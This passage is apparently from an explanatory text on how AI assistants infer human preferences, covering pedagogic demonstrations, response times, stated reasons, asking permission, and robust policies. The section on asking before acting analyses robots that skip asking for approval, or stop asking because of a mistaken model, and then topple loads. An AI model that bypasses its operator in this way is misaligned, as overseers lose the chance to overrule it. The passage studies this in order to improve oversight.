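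Expecting a person to teach also does harm if the person is not teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement and has to infer whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is not teaching uses grass and pavement equally often, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot initially assigns a 50% probability to grass being allowed, then sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is not teaching, that probability falls to one third. If it assumes the person is teaching, the probability falls to zero, and no later observation can raise it.

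The opposite mistake is less serious. Milli and Dragan prove that the four possible pairs always rank as follows, from best to worst:

1. A teacher and a robot that expects teaching
2. A teacher and a robot that does not expect it
3. A person who is not teaching and a robot that does not expect it
4. A person who is not teaching and a robot that expects it

The proof takes three steps. Pair 1 is at least as good as pair 2 because a robot that expects teaching responds to a teacher in the best possible way. Pair 2 is at least as good as pair 3 because teaching, by definition, does at least as well as not teaching when the robot does not expect teaching. Pair 3 is at least as good as pair 4 because a robot that expects no teaching responds in the best possible way to someone who is not teaching.

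Milli and Dragan then tested the ranking on data from 60 people who had moved through grids with safe and dangerous colours. Some of these people knew that a learner would see their path. As predicted, the robot did worst when it modelled people as teaching but they were not. Even with people who were trying to teach, it was slightly less accurate when it modelled them as teaching, although the difference was not statistically significant. Milli and Dragan suggest that people vary in how much they teach, but letting the robot estimate this for each person made no difference. They also found that a model that predicts people better can lead to worse inferences about their goals.

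### How long people take to choose

Two people may make the same choice, one immediately and the other after long hesitation. Under the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard model in psychology, a person comparing two options gathers noisy evidence about which she prefers and decides when the balance of evidence reaches a threshold for either option. She tends to decide sooner when her preference is stronger. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula if the observer ignores response times.

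When people disagree, the time they take to choose can provide information about their preferences that their choices don't. The table compares two populations in which each person chooses once between A and B. Preferences are positive for A and negative for B, and the scale is set so that an indifferent person takes 10 seconds on average.

| | Everyone prefers A by 0.025 | 70% prefer A by 0.5, and 30% prefer B by 3 |
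|---|---|---|
| Average preference | 0.025 | −0.55 |
| Share who pick A | 51% | 51% |
| Average time of those who pick A | 10.0 seconds | 9.2 seconds |
| Average time of those who pick B | 10.0 seconds | 5.6 seconds |

The choices alone suggest that A is slightly better in both populations, but the response times show that many people who chose B in the second population felt strongly about it. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) that an observer can recover the average preference from choices and response times, even if each person is anonymous and chooses only once. In their tests on simulated and real choices, the error of a method that used only the choices eventually stopped shrinking, while their method did about as well as one that was given the threshold. For observers who know the threshold, *A General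 Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) gives estimates that converge at a rate of 1/n for n choices.

This requires a new assumption. Echenique and colleagues do not need to know the threshold, but their main results assume that everyone has the same one. A cautious person with a threshold twice as high takes four times as long over an even choice, and an observer who overlooks this will underestimate how strongly she feels about other choices. The recorded time also includes time spent reading and understanding the options, which depends on their length and on the reader. People nevertheless often use such cues. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites experiments in which people inferred the strength of others' preferences from their response times, for example while bargaining.

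A fast choice shows that a person is strongly drawn to an option, but not whether they endorse it. The woman who eats biscuits late at night may reach for them without hesitation even if she doesn't endorse eating them.

### Reasons and second opinions

People can also explain their choices. The man who buys a lottery ticket every Friday might say that he knows he will lose and enjoys the suspense. This explanation can separate his beliefs from his wants, which watching him buy 500 tickets could not, but only if he is sincere and understands his own motives. A man who is embarrassed about hoping to get rich might say the same thing.

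A gambler's sister may say that he is fooling himself. Judgements like hers are evidence about which of his actions are mistakes, which his behaviour alone does not settle. A designer who collects many of them no longer has to decide this alone, but must still decide whose judgements count, and whether the sister is describing his goal or her own dislike of gambling. If several people who know him agree, it may be because they share good evidence or merely because they share a prejudice.

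An observer who uses reasons and second opinions therefore still needs normative assumptions, but they are now about how wants produce statements instead of how wants produce actions. This can be an improvement, because the assumption that people usually mean what they say is easier to defend than the assumption that every regular habit is a preference. Someone who gives a misleading answer can also correct it when the observer acts on it.

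### Asking before acting

An assistant that must act on an uncertain estimate can ask for permission first. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) analyses a case in which each side knows something the other does not. For example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot can sense whether the shelf is sound, which the operator cannot see, but only the operator knows how much she minds a toppled load.

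If she minds, a retrieval is worth 430 to her when the shelf is sound and −840 when it is damaged. Stopping the robot is worth 0, and asking her costs 100. When the robot knows that the shelf is damaged, asking costs 100 for certain and saves 840 if she minds, so it is worthwhile if

probability that she minds > 100/840 ≈ 0.12

The robot puts this probability at 0.5, so it should ask. However, the operator believes only 30% of such shelves are damaged. If she does not take the robot's question as a warning, she expects a retrieval to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and lets it go ahead. The robot predicts this, so it does not ask, and it topples the load. The robot and the operator want the same outcome, and together they know enough to avoid the accident. If they have agreed that the robot asks only when a shelf is damaged, she stops it every time it asks. The agreement is worth an average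 of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per retrieval across sound and damaged shelves.

Without an agreement, the operator may still learn from accidents. The robot can also teach her what its questions mean by asking whenever a shelf is damaged, even though she ignores the first warning. Tong shows that this is better than never asking if the probability that she minds exceeds the earlier threshold divided by the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, the probability must exceed 0.13.

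A robot that is confident in a wrong model will stop asking. Suppose it asks about three retrievals and the operator approves them all. The robot assumes that someone who minds toppled loads would approve only half of such requests, while someone who doesn't mind would approve all of them. It therefore lowers the probability that she minds from 50% to 11%, which is below the threshold for asking. In fact she approved them because she could not see the damage, and would have done so whether she minded or not. Her approvals were no evidence about her goal, so the probability should have stayed at 50%. Asking would then still be worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average for each damaged shelf, provided she now understood the warning.

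The mistake also keeps the robot from getting the evidence that could correct it. In Tong's model, the operator can overrule the robot only after it asks, and the robot sees the results of its actions but not how much she minds them. Once it stops asking, it stays 89% sure that she does not care, no matter how many loads it topples.

### Choices that are acceptable under every goal

When nobody is available to ask, the assistant can look for a policy that is acceptable under every goal it has not ruled out. If acceptable means close to the best policy under each goal, there may be no such policy, as with the guest who wants his window either always open or always closed. There is always one if the policy only has to do as well as the person herself, because an exact copy of her behaviour gets the same results as she does under any goal.

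Chakraborty and Ma examine how many demonstrations it takes to come within ε of this standard for all N candidate reward functions at once. With two or more responses, the number of demonstrations is again of order 1/ε. But offering more than two may no longer help much, because the number of demonstrations can grow with ln N even when k is large.

To improve on a person's behaviour, an assistant must first rule out some goals. Suppose its candidates include 1 − R for every reward function R. Any policy that earns more than the person's under R then earns less under 1 − R by the same amount, so the only policies that never do worse than the person's are those that earn exactly the same under every candidate. Limited optimisation of a crude proxy does not avoid this problem, because it helps only if increasing the proxy tends to serve the person's actual goals.

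An assistant can do better with a shorter list of possible goals. Under every goal the estate agent considers possible, his client would accept at least five extra minutes of travel for a garden. He can therefore recommend a house with a garden four minutes further out than the flat without asking her. The recommendation is safe only if his list is right, and the list leaves out the possibility that she hates gardening.
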